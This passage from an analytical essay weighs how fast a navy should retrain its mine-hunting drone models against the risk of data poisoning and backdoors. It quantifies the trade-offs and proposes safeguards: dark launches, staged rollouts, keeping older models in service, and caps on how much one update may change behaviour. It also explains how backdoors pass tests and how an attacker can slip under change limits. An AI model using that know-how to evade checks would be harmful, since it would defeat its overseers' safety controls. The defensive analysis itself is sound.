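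The calculation also assumes that each poisoned batch spoils only one model. If the batch stays in the archive and spoils four updates in a row, waiting saves 1.6 points and becomes the slightly better option.

Adding a three-week wait would also preserve most of what AMMO has achieved. The six-day cycle would become 27 days, which is still 85% shorter than six months. At a loss of half a point a week, a model has lost 13 points when its data is six months old and about two when its data is 27 days old.

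### Why the average misleads for a backdoor

Averages give a very poor idea of the danger from a backdoor, because all the harm comes at a moment the enemy chooses.

Suppose drones normally find 90% of mines, and a backdoor makes them miss every mine with a certain coating. If the enemy uses that coating on one day of the year, accuracy falls to zero that day, and the yearly average drops by 90 / 365, or about 0.25 percentage points. Waiting three weeks lowers the average six times as much, but the enemy chooses the day the backdoor is used and will probably pick one when a fleet has to pass through the strait.

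To count the mines left in the water, suppose 20 lie in the channel and the drones search it twice. Assume for now that the second search is as likely to find each remaining mine as the first search was.

| Model on the drones | Mines left after one search | Mines left after two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and clean, finds 90% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Clean but three weeks older, finds 88.5% | 2.3 | 0.26 |
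| Backdoored, coating on every mine | 20 | 20 |

Searching twice removes most of the harm done by an older model, but it does nothing about the backdoor.

If there is a 2% chance that the fresh model has the backdoor, and waiting halves that chance, waiting removes about 0.20 expected mines from the channel and adds only 0.06, so the same 2% that favoured immediate release now favours waiting. If the second search repeats the mistakes of the first, however, waiting adds 0.3 expected mines and removes 0.18, so immediate release is better again. The real effect is probably between these two cases, because a second pass from a different angle will find some but not all of the missed mines.

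Checks are unlikely to catch half of all backdoors, because a model with a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests. This makes waiting for checks less useful. But the expected number of mines understates the harm a backdoor could do, which strengthens the case for waiting. A commander who expects two mines can plan for them, while one who has been told that a channel is clear could lose several ships there in a morning.

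A fixed waiting period for every update is therefore a crude safeguard, because the model loses accuracy with each week of delay and the most dangerous kind of poison may still get through. Several other arrangements would give a force most of the speed of fast retraining with less of the risk.

### Separate paths for urgent and consequential updates

A force can release some updates quickly and others slowly, depending on what happens if the model is wrong. SensorMAX updates can go out quickly, at least when the system only points out sounds to a helicopter crew, who can listen for themselves. Updates should go out more slowly for a model that declares a channel clear or guides a weapon without an operator.

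The division can run through a single model's output. In mine-hunting, a missed mine is usually far worse than a false alarm. The Navy could let a newly retrained model add warnings immediately, but not remove any. If the old model marks an object and the new one does not, the warning stays until the new model has passed the slower checks. A backdoor that hides mines would then fail against every mine the old model recognises. (It would still work on a new type of mine that the old model has never seen.)

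An armed drone should follow the reverse rule and attack only if both the old and new models classify the object as a target, so that a poisoned update alone cannot make it attack a timber trailer. However, it will then pass over new equipment that only the new model recognises, unless an operator confirms the target.

Both rules require running two models at once, which takes more computing power than some drones have. Latent AI reports that its software made AMMO's models run four times faster, so running two optimised models one after the other would take about half as long as running one did before.

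The two paths also have to stay separate during training. If the fast model labels data for the slow one, those pseudo-labels can carry poison past the checks.

### Trial running beside the old model

In a "dark launch", the old model stays in use while the new one runs alongside it. This causes less delay than keeping all recent data out of training, because the new model has already learned from that data and can take over as soon as it passes its checks.

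A short trial is enough to find a large general fault. Suppose the Navy places 20 dummy mines on a test range and rejects any model that misses six or more. A model that finds 90% of mines would fail about 1% of the time by chance. If its detection rate fell by 40 percentage points, to 50%, it would fail about 98% of the time. The drones could probably run that test in a day, so the Navy would not need to wait three weeks to catch the fault in the first calculation.

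A smaller loss is much harder to see with only 20 dummies, because a model that finds 85% of them looks nearly the same as one that finds 90%. A backdoored model will also pass unless one of the dummies carries the trigger. Varying the dummies' coatings, shapes and surroundings between trials slightly raises the chance that one will, and makes it harder for an enemy watching the range to predict the next test.

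### Release to a few units first

Software companies often give an update to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone else. A navy could do the same by installing each new model on five drones out of 100 and waiting a week or two before updating the rest. A general fault would then affect few missions, and the other 95 drones would still have a working model.

The usual staged rollout does little against a backdoor, because a patient enemy will keep the trigger hidden until the whole fleet has the update. It is better to always keep some drones on a model that is a few weeks older, and to search every important channel once with each model.

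In the channel with 20 coated mines, the backdoored model finds none, but the older model then finds 88.5% of them, leaving 2.3 instead of 20. When both models are clean, the mixed pair leaves 0.23 mines, compared with 0.20 if both drones had the fresh model. The navy therefore loses very little by mixing models when both are clean, and clears many more mines if the fresh one is backdoored.

This works only if the older model predates the poison. An enemy who began months earlier could have corrupted both models, so one should be much older or trained without field recordings. The drones that get updates first should also change from time to time, or an enemy could learn which ones to study.

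### Limits on how far one update may change behaviour

A force can also limit how much a single update may change the model's answers. For example, it could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of images and hold back any update that changes more than 2% of the answers, or more than 5% for any one type of mine.

The limit should send an update to a person for review rather than reject it, because some of the most valuable updates will exceed it. In the civilian Prom study, updating the models improved their accuracy so much that any sensible limit would have stopped the update. The first snow or a new type of mine could require a change nearly as large. Reviewers can check whether the changed answers match something people have confirmed, such as a new mine that divers have recovered.

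An attacker can stay under the limit by spreading changes over several updates. Ten updates that each change 2% of the answers can change up to 20% in total, and at AMMO's pace ten updates would take two months. Each new model therefore also needs to be compared with a version from before the current campaign, with a larger limit for the total change.
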